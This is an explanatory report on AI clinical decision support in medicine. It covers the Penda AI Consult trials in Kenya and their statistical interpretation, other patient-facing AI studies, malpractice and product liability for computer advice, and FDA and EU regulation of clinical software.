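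In March Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and managers showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month (confidence interval −3% to 11%), compared with 13% afterwards. Penda also made the software faster and more reliable in this period, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Clinicians who know that managers are counting their red warnings may also learn to write notes that avoid triggering them.

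The software produced red warnings for two patients who died, and Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat whose clinician did not have the tool, so nobody could see the several warnings it recorded. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen whose clinician did have it. Its warnings recommended oxygen, but this was early in the first month, when warnings did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

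### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster-randomised trial of whether patients did better with such a system, run in all 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients, to limit contamination between the groups. They enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347, after excluding those they could not follow up and those who had seen more than one officer.

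The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and being harmed by problems such as a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure.

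| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish that the tool reduced treatment failure. The reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

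### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw figures give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly against the tool, while the adjusted ratio favours it. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but a likely cause is that the proportion of patients seen with the tool differed widely between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

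An example with invented figures for two clinics shows how this can happen:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,500 (2.2%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

These figures are an example of Simpson's paradox. Patients do better with the tool within each clinic but worse with it when the clinics are combined, because two thirds of the tool group attended the clinic where treatment fails more often.

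The adjusted analysis mostly avoids this problem by comparing patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for some officers having more failures than others, which could have contributed to the reversal. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

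The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but the adjustment is based on little data because there were fewer than two failures per officer. Readers can come away with opposite impressions depending on which figure they see. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw 2.2% and 2.0%, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. In absolute terms, the adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more.

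### Better notes and partly followed warnings

The physician panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for completeness. All three confidence intervals were well above 1.

The trial found no such improvement in particular decisions. Officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, to diagnose high blood pressure or to identify malnourished children. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real effects. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system.

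The panel then examined 1,000 red warnings. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. It rated the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases (4.2%).

Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. This is a much better response than drug alerts received in some studies. Yet the panel thought the officer's response was clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases. Officers had partly followed the advice in at least 289 of the 716 unjustified cases, since there were only 232 rejections and 195 full acceptances. An officer might, for instance, order a missing test but still prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic.

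### Four explanations for the result

The simplest explanation is that the tool did not help patients, and the trial cannot rule this out even though treatment plans improved. Better care does not always lead to fewer return visits. In the 2025 study, patients who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). A patient who is rightly sent home without an antibiotic may come back dissatisfied and be counted as a treatment failure.

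The trial may also have had too few treatment failures to detect a benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would be remarkable for any decision support program. The confidence interval makes a benefit that large unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. A trial with similar assumptions would need roughly 40,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%. NPR quotes an estimate of 139,000 from Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, but that number probably refers to hospital admissions and deaths, for which the trial report says more than 100,000 patients would be needed.

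Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She saw a yellow message about his fast heart rate, and when she listened to his chest she heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Without the message she would have sent him home, and if he had stayed well for two weeks, the trial would have recorded no failure.

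A third possibility is that care at Penda was already good enough to leave little room for better short-term outcomes. Among patients treated without AI Consult, 98% avoided treatment failure. An earlier rule-based program, together with other quality work, had raised the share of care that followed guidelines from 40% to over 90%. There was still plenty of room for better decisions, since the physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in more than half of visits without AI Consult.

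Finally, officers may have ignored too much good advice. The trial offered no incentives to follow it, and in 2025 the tool had done little to improve treatment until Penda began coaching. Ignored advice probably reduced the tool's effect on decisions, but it can explain only part of the result for patients. In the 2025 study, about 40% of visits without the tool would have ended with an unresolved red warning. If that was also true in the trial, at least 19 out of 20 such patients had no treatment failure, so even following every warning could not have helped most of them within two weeks.

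The comparison group may also have benefited from AI Consult. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers in that group may already have learned from the tool, and officers in the same clinic could discuss cases.

The best-supported reading is that the tool improved decisions somewhat, but that most patients would have recovered anyway and the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit to the rest. Low adherence probably reduced that benefit.

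Both studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed. A better model might notice problems that GPT-4o missed and raise fewer unnecessary warnings. Njeri found the advice rarely wrong, but helpful only about half the time. However, the panel already approved of most of GPT-4o's red warnings, and a more accurate model would not by itself make officers act on them. It also would not make treatment failure more common and therefore easier to study.

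### Other tests with real patients

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), Tao, Zhou and colleagues tested a chatbot that questioned patients before they saw a specialist, then gave the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomised patients at two hospitals in western China to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. They analysed 2,069 patients.

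Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading the chatbot's report than the usual one, which left a net saving of about a minute per patient. But the patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot. Basu (2026) objects in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* that some of the saving was work moved from doctors to patients.

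Specialists also rated the chatbot's reports 3.69 out of 5 for usefulness in coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the usual reports. But the usual report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have scored better. The shorter consultations are stronger evidence, because the researchers took the times from electronic records.

The trial found no detectable difference in what specialists wrote about diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues see this as a sign that specialists did not simply copy the chatbot's suggestions. It also means there is no evidence that the chatbot improved their decisions. Basu points out that the trial did not measure whether diagnoses were correct or whether patients were harmed. A shorter visit could be worse for the patient if the doctor misses something.

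Google's AMIE, another system that interviews patients, is at an earlier stage. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the study's safety rules, although they corrected or added to up to six. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it suggests that a larger trial would be reasonable but does not indicate whether patients benefited.

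Language models can also take over writing that doctors already have to do, as PUFF did with lung-function reports. In *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, Yesil (2026) reports that summaries AI drafted from electronic records carried lower safety risks than those written by rushed doctors, and that clinicians were willing to sign them.

### Whether low use is still the problem

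Far more doctors use AI than ever used MYCIN or QMR. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of physicians using AI in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026. That figure includes the use of documentation and scheduling tools, so we cannot infer from it how many doctors consult a language model about a diagnosis.

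*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant built into the record system of a European university hospital. According to the hospital's records, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations over five months, and more than half of the clinicians used it at least once a week. They mainly looked up information and got help with documentation. Users averaged only about three conversations a month, so most decisions at the hospital were probably still made without it.

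Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports a trial in which doctors tended to ignore a generative AI assistant even though it was available to them.

Medical AI as a whole is therefore no longer little used, though diagnostic advice that doctors have to request may still be. Penda solved that problem by running AI Consult automatically, but officers fully followed only a fifth of the red warnings that the panel reviewed. Because the software checks every visit, a count of visits doesn't show whether clinicians use its advice. Penda's left-in-red rate is more informative if someone also checks whether clinicians changed the patient's care or only the notes.

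## Liability for computer advice, 1985 to 2026

AI Consult recorded each warning and whether the clinician resolved it. If a patient later comes to harm, a lawyer can use a record like this to ask why the clinician ignored or trusted the software. Doctors and developers have worried about such questions since the first expert systems. Most of the legal writing on these questions concerns the United States.

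### Negligence and product liability

A patient who sues a doctor usually claims negligence. The patient must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this caused the injury (Mello and Guha, 2024, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*). The standard of care is the conduct a court expects of a reasonable clinician in the same position. A bad result alone does not prove negligence, so a patient who is badly harmed because a doctor examined them competently but missed a rare disease may have no claim.

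Product liability makes the makers and sellers of faulty products responsible for the injuries they cause. In its strict form, an injured patient need not show that the maker was careless, only that a defect made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury. In a textbook chapter, Goodman, Cushman and INTERNIST-1 co-developer Randolph Miller (2014) describe this standard as perfection, because a maker may owe damages even if only one item in ten million is defective.

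A ladder with a cracked rung is easier to call defective than a diagnostic program is. According to Mello and Guha, a patient who sues a manufacturer in most American states has to show that a reasonable, safer design existed and that the injury was foreseeable. A program that misses one cancer in ten is not obviously defective if nobody could have built a better one. American courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product, because it is not a physical object.

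### The 1985 analysis

Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, examined the legal status of programs that give medical advice and found few if any definitive answers. As Goodman and Cushman restate the reasoning, courts treat medical care as a service, and a doctor who consults a program is using a tool to provide that service, so the ordinary rules of negligence apply. The program resembles a human consultant. If a doctor follows a specialist's poor advice, the patient can still sue the doctor.

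The doctor remains answerable because the doctor holds the licence, knows the patient and can refuse the advice. The patient might also sue the developer, but the developer can reply that the doctor made the decision. If a company sells a program directly to patients, no clinician reviews the advice before they act on it, and courts are more likely to apply strict product liability.

A doctor could also be negligent for not using a program. Once the standard of care includes consulting one, a patient could sue a doctor for a mistake that the program would have prevented. The doctors whom Teach and Shortliffe surveyed in 1981 disliked this prospect.

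### One case with four outcomes

Suppose doctors customarily treat a serious infection with a certain dose of an antibiotic, and a program recommends twice that dose for one patient. The advice is right if the patient needs the double dose, and wrong if the usual dose would work and the double dose would cause kidney damage.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows it and gives the double dose | The patient recovers and has no claim | The drug harms the patient, and the doctor is probably liable for departing from customary care |
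| Doctor rejects it and gives the usual dose | The infection harms the patient, but the doctor gave customary care and is probably not liable | The patient recovers and has no claim |

A doctor who rejects the program's advice is fairly safe from liability whether the advice is right or wrong. Suppose the program is right for 90 of 100 patients. A doctor who always follows it helps 90 patients and harms 10, who may all have good claims. A doctor who always rejects it fails 90 patients, but none of them has a good claim.

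Price, Gerke and Cohen made this argument in *JAMA* in 2019. They concluded, in a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, that doctors are legally safest using medical AI as "a confirmatory tool". But a program that only confirms what the doctor intended cannot correct the doctor's mistakes. The conflict also grows as programs improve, because if a program outperforms the best doctors, its advice will differ from theirs more often. MedTech Dive reports that the three also thought AI might eventually become part of the standard of care, which would give doctors a reason to follow it.

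The argument applies only to unusual advice. If the program had recommended the usual dose and the doctor had given half of it, the doctor would have both departed from customary care and ignored a warning. Most of the advice doctors have ignored was ordinary, such as checking a patient's potassium or avoiding a dangerous drug combination. A legal preference for customary care therefore explains little of the low use of reminders and alerts. It might matter more for a program like Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations could differ from local practice.

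Custom may also be losing some of its legal force. The American Law Institute publishes Restatements, summaries of the law that judges often consult but do not have to follow. Its 2024 Restatement on medical malpractice defines the standard as the care that similar clinicians regard as competent. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* quotes the Restatement's comment that it "should be no defense" that many others provide equally deficient care. Where courts adopt this rule, a doctor who rejects well-tested advice could lose a case even if most colleagues would have done the same.

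### What mock jurors decided

If a malpractice case reaches a jury, the jurors decide whether the doctor acted reasonably. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia et al., 2021) tested how jurors might judge this, using a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a case in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. The versions differed in whether an AI system had recommended standard or nonstandard care and whether the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation.

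Doctors who accepted advice to give standard care faced less blame than doctors who rejected it, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Doctors who rejected nonstandard advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. These results give doctors a reason to accept standard advice. They also suggest that rejecting nonstandard advice, like the double dose in the example, protects doctors less than legal doctrine implies.

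Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked people to judge two cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan. More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The radiologist missed a brain bleed in one case, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage, and a lung cancer in the other, where the patient died. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that when AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had missed the problem too.

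Bernstein warned that a radiologist who misses a finding could be at greater legal risk if AI had flagged it than if no AI had been used. This pushes doctors to order another test whenever the software flags something, even if they think it is wrong. Such defensive medicine costs money and worries patients.

Fewer participants sided against the radiologist when the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong. Jurors sometimes need that information to judge fairly. The older mammography software, for example, made thousands of false marks for each one that might have helped a radiologist find another cancer. A juror who sees only the correct mark might think the radiologist was obviously careless to ignore it.

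In a 2026 follow-up, Bernstein's team varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. About 75% of participants found fault with a radiologist who had read it once, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The difference pushes doctors towards reading each scan twice, much as the FDA specified for ImageChecker.

However, a second reading takes time, so a hospital that bought the software to save work might lose much of the benefit. It may not improve accuracy either, since doctors in one GPT-4 trial did no better when they gave their own opinion first. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

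Few real claims reach a jury. Of the malpractice claims against doctors that closed between 2016 and 2018, 65% were dropped, withdrawn or dismissed, according to figures cited by the American Medical Association. Only 6% ended in a trial verdict, and doctors won 89% of those, so patients won at trial in fewer than 1% of claims. Most of the other 29% presumably ended in settlements. Mock jurors' opinions could still matter in settlements, because patients' lawyers will ask for more money if they expect a jury to blame the doctor.

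### What court records show

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The small number of decisions is good evidence that judges have rarely ruled on medical software, but weaker evidence that such software rarely harms anyone, because many injured patients never sue and settlements usually leave no published decision.

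Some of the cases concerned software that manages care. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a confusing screen allegedly led doctors to believe they had scheduled a medication when they had not. Others concerned software inside devices such as infusion pumps. Patients often lost because they could not identify a specific design flaw. Mello and Guha expect flaws in AI to be harder still to identify, because even experts may be unable to explain an output.

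A New Jersey case shows that patients who sue over a program's advice do not always need a software expert. A woman died after her doctor prescribed an unusual two-drug combination for weight loss, which a program had allegedly endorsed. Her husband sued both the doctor and the company that supplied the program. The trial court ended the case after ruling that his medical expert, a physician, could not judge the program because he was not a software expert. Weiss (2018), in *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?*, explains that an appeals court revived it because a physician is qualified to say whether the drugs were appropriate, whoever or whatever recommended them. The appeals court did not decide how accurate such a program has to be, or whether the supplier could escape liability because a doctor wrote the prescription.

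Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* gives the Alabama Supreme Court's account of the best-known case about computer advice. In 2015 a 29-year-old man whose father had died of an inherited heart defect went to a clinic that used a heart-screening program called HeartWise. Staff tested him and sent the measurements to the company, whose software labelled his heart ultrasound normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound images before the patient died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

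In 2023 a court rejected a negligence claim against the software developer HeartWise by a patient's widow. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, attributes this to the company's licence, which left final decisions to the doctors. The court also gave other reasons in its full opinion, available on FindLaw. The widow's complaint was about diagnosis, which was the doctors' job, and her experts did not testify that HeartWise had designed the program badly. One of them, a cardiologist, said the program suited people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29. The court also allowed a fraud claim about HeartWise's advertising to continue. The case is therefore weak evidence that a licence clause alone protects a developer.

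The court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors only because their request for judgment had not addressed those claims. It did not decide that the doctors should have questioned the software, although Mello and Guha's summary gives the impression that the court sent the case to trial for that reason.

### Whether liability has reduced use

There is much more evidence that people feared liability than that it kept use low. Mello told Stanford Medicine that lawyers were strongly warning clients about the risks of AI, although she and Guha had not found any advising against its use in medicine. She thought the warnings could make hospitals too cautious. Michael Bruno, a radiologist who worked on the 2026 mock-juror study, told Penn State that liability was a potential barrier to investment in AI. These informed opinions do not show how many doctors or hospitals went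 without a program because of the law.

Doctors' behavior suggests that liability has usually had little effect on their use of computer advice. MYCIN's developers did not mention liability when they explained why they never tried it on the wards. American radiologists, who face a high risk of lawsuits, adopted mammography software quickly once Medicare paid for it, even though dismissing one of its marks could later count against them. In some hospitals, doctors overrode nearly all drug alerts. They would probably have overridden fewer if fear of lawsuits governed their response to computers.

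This evidence is indirect, and fear of liability may still have stopped some hospitals from buying particular products. A better test would compare the use of one program in similar states before and after one of them changed its liability law.

Liability may have influenced how hospitals use programs more than whether they use them. If a doctor has to approve every result, the developer has a defence and the patient has someone to sue. But reviewing results takes time, which can cancel the savings that would have made the program attractive.

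### Contracts that move the risk

A hospital and a developer can agree in advance who will pay if something goes wrong. In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover some of the other's losses. If a court orders a developer to pay a patient $1 million because of a software error, a hospital that has agreed to indemnify the developer bears the cost. The patient did not sign the contract and can generally still sue either the hospital or the developer.

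Developers also use disclaimers to limit their liability. Mello noted in 2024 that OpenAI, in its terms for ChatGPT, told people not to use it for medical decisions and disclaimed liability for injuries. Courts have historically not let product makers avoid responsibility for personal injury this way, but injured people have less certain protection where software does not count as a product.

Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate contracts under which developers pay for errors in a program's output and hospitals pay for errors caused by poor installation or misuse. They also recommend that the contracts require a minimum level of insurance. In 2024 they thought hospitals had a strong bargaining position because many developers were competing for their business. That advantage may be smaller with the few companies that make the most capable models. Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability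 battle over medical AI is coming* that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between those companies and hospitals over responsibility for AI agents.

The maker of IDx-DR, the autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, accepted contractual liability for the test's diagnoses. A family doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph cannot check the result, and would have good reason to refuse the test if they were liable for its mistakes. IDx-DR is also unusually easy to insure, because it answers one question at a fixed cutoff and a trial has measured its error rate. A language model that comments on any patient has no single error rate from which an insurer could calculate a premium. A clinic that received a positive result from IDx-DR and failed to refer the patient would probably still be liable for that failure.

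Other companies may follow. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, and Anderson told Tanner that the state was considering shared liability.

### The position in December 2026

According to Anderson, the doctor or hospital remains responsible in most American states when care involving AI harms a patient. The AMA wants to change this. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems and criticises indemnification clauses that favour vendors. In November the AMA called for laws that protect doctors who use an AI product as intended and require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

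The AMA has an interest in protecting doctors, but part of its case is strong. If a program bases its advice on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results, the doctor may be unable to tell. A hospital may also require doctors to use the program. But broad protection from liability would remove one reason for doctors to check the advice, and automation bias is already a problem.

Three state laws deal with parts of the problem, but none settles how a doctor, a hospital and a developer should divide the cost of a wrong diagnosis. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. Alabama's SB 63, which took effect in October, requires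 health insurers that use AI to approve treatments to certify that they monitor its accuracy, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*.

Courts have not settled liability for computer advice either. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. In medicine, however, HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds no clear framework in claims against AI developers. The small number of medical decisions supports this more cautious view.

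The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI and programs that run on remote computers. An injured patient does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if the patient shows that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract, and a doctor's mistake does not reduce that liability.

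Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Not every wrong answer is therefore a defect, and courts will have to decide how the definition applies to a program that everyone knows is sometimes wrong. Each country's law still governs doctors' own liability for negligence, so a European doctor who follows bad advice may still have to defend that decision. The old directive, which dates from 1985 and does not mention software, still covers programs already on the market.

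## Regulators and hospital review, 1987 to 2026

Unlike courts, regulators and hospital committees can examine a program before a patient is harmed. American regulators have mostly left a program's diagnostic advice alone as long as a doctor decided whether to act on it.

### The FDA's draft policy of 1987

A 1976 law gave the FDA authority over medical devices, defined broadly enough to include software intended for diagnosis or treatment. In 1987 the agency published a draft policy on which programs it would regulate. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) lists the exemptions: teaching programs, programs that doctors wrote for their own practice, and any program that left room for "competent human intervention". If a doctor could judge the advice and reject it, the maker did not have to notify the FDA before selling the program.

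The FDA never finalized its draft software policy. At a public workshop, FDA official Harvey Rudolph explained that the agency still had no software policy, and said that applying every device rule to all medical software would be a "tremendous burden" on the agency and on medicine (FDA, 1996). Watson and colleagues nevertheless describe the draft as the FDA's working policy for almost 20 years.

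The FDA did review software that interpreted images and signals, such as ImageChecker for mammograms. Another official at the workshop, Mark Massi, said reviewers worried less about the accuracy of an electrocardiogram program if a suitable physician would check its output. But doctors without the expertise to check the output also used these programs, so the FDA routinely asked for performance figures for each possible interpretation.

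A program such as QMR, which gave a doctor a list of possible diagnoses, fits the 1987 exemption well. MYCIN's developers had stopped work on its knowledge base nine years before the draft appeared. The need for FDA approval therefore does little to explain why doctors rarely used the early expert systems.

### The four tests in the 2016 law

In December 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To be exempt, a program has to pass four tests, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The table applies the tests to a program that suggests antibiotics, a modern equivalent of MYCIN adapted from one of the FDA's examples.

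| Test | How the antibiotic program passes | A change that would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals | It uses symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | It also analyses laboratory spectroscopy data to identify the infection |
| It works from accepted medical information | Doctors already use these facts to choose antibiotics | It uses a measurement with no established link to the choice |
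| It supports a health professional's decision without directing it | It lists suitable antibiotics for the doctor to consider | It gives its advice directly to the patient |
| The professional can review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on it | It shows the guideline, the patient's details and any missing data | The decision is too urgent for the doctor to check |

MYCIN's advice on meningitis might fail the fourth test, because bacterial meningitis can kill within hours. Sepsis alarms, such as those from Epic's model, count as devices for the same reason.

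A program that passes all four tests can be sold without anyone showing the FDA that its advice is right, so under the law it is up to the doctor to notice mistakes.

### The 2022 guidance and its revision

The FDA first interpreted the tests narrowly. Under its 2022 guidance, a program that gave one answer instead of a list, or calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease, was a device. The law firm Cooley (2023) noted that the guidance contained conditions not in the statute. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argued that the agency's position could keep useful AI out of electronic health records, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The current chairman of the Senate health committee was also a critic, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

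The FDA relaxed its position on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. If only one option is clinically appropriate, a program may now recommend only that option. Strictly, such a program still fails the third test, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that this leaves the agency free to reverse its position.

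The FDA applies the same policy to some risk scores. It will not enforce the rules against a program that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that developers cannot tell where the limit lies between these examples.

The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, according to *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, think the agency's past policy on low-risk software was sometimes too conservative. But they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of safety, because some of the risk scores may not have been properly validated.

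The fourth test also assumes that a doctor with enough time will catch bad advice. The FDA acknowledges automation bias and considers it especially dangerous in urgent decisions. Yet even doctors who had time and had been trained to evaluate a model's output did worse on written cases when researchers had put mistakes into its advice. The assumption behind the exemption is therefore probably too optimistic for persuasive programs such as language models, though it is more reasonable for a vaccine reminder, which a doctor can check quickly.

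### What clearance shows about benefit

Software that counts as a device usually reaches the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Mintz's *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021) explains that the FDA has sometimes had to compare stand-alone software with older devices that included hardware. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device can use the de novo route, as IDx-DR did, and high-risk devices need premarket approval.

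Clearance means the FDA considers a product about as safe and effective as an earlier one for a stated use. If the earlier product never improved patients' health, a new one can match it without improving their health either.

Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices that it had authorised by August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%). Only 41 of those studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, and only 12 were randomised. Together, these two groups cover at most about 6% of all the devices. For 218 devices, the summary stated that there had been no clinical study. These figures show that 510(k) clearance often does not require clinical data, although Watson and colleagues, who worked in industry, say that it does.

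In a similar review of 691 devices, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 1% of the summaries reported patient outcomes. Makers may have done outcome studies that the summaries omit or that came after clearance. Some products also don't need a randomised trial. If software only measures the size of a heart chamber on a scan, comparing its results with expert measurements may be enough. A claim that software will prevent deaths or find cancers earlier needs stronger evidence.

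Even premarket approval, the strictest route, does not guarantee a benefit. ImageChecker received it, yet software of that kind did not help radiologists find more cancers in everyday practice. IDx-DR's trial took place in primary care, so its authorisation gave buyers more evidence of accuracy in practice, but did not show whether patients would keep more of their sight.

### The rules in Europe

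The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause.

The EU regulates some software that American law exempts. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 ruling by the EU's highest court on software that helps doctors prescribe. The court held that a function is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. In the United States, an ordinary drug-interaction alert passes the four tests for exemption.

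European approval doesn't show that a program improves care either. Prof. Valmed was approved, but doctors were no more accurate with it than with ordinary searching.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies these duties to software that reads prostate scans and passes uncertain ones to a radiologist. Hospitals would have to assign qualified staff to oversee the software and know when to override it. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has no specific requirement of this kind.

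These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest.

### The 1997 proposal for local committees

In 1996 the FDA invited discussion of how it should regulate clinical software. Randolph Miller, who co-developed INTERNIST-1, and Reed Gardner, who had worked on the HELP record system in Salt Lake City, replied on behalf of several professional organisations. *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems* (Miller and Gardner, 1997) proposed four categories of risk, each with a corresponding level of oversight. Under this proposal, the FDA would exempt most programs and concentrate on high-risk ones that gave a competent person little chance to intervene.

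Hospital committees would oversee the rest. One argument for this was that the FDA had the budget to regulate only a limited number of systems. A local committee can also see how a program works with the hospital's own records, staff and patients, which a federal reviewer cannot. Miller and Gardner had both built clinical software, so they had an interest in lighter federal rules, but later experience supports their case for local review. For example, Epic's revised sepsis model needed very different cutoffs at different health systems.

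### How a hospital committee works today

A hospital review committee typically includes clinicians, data specialists, and people responsible for safety, privacy and purchasing. It starts by asking what problem the tool would solve, who would act on its output and how the developer tested it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about reports that give a single accuracy figure or leave out the conditions in which the software fails.

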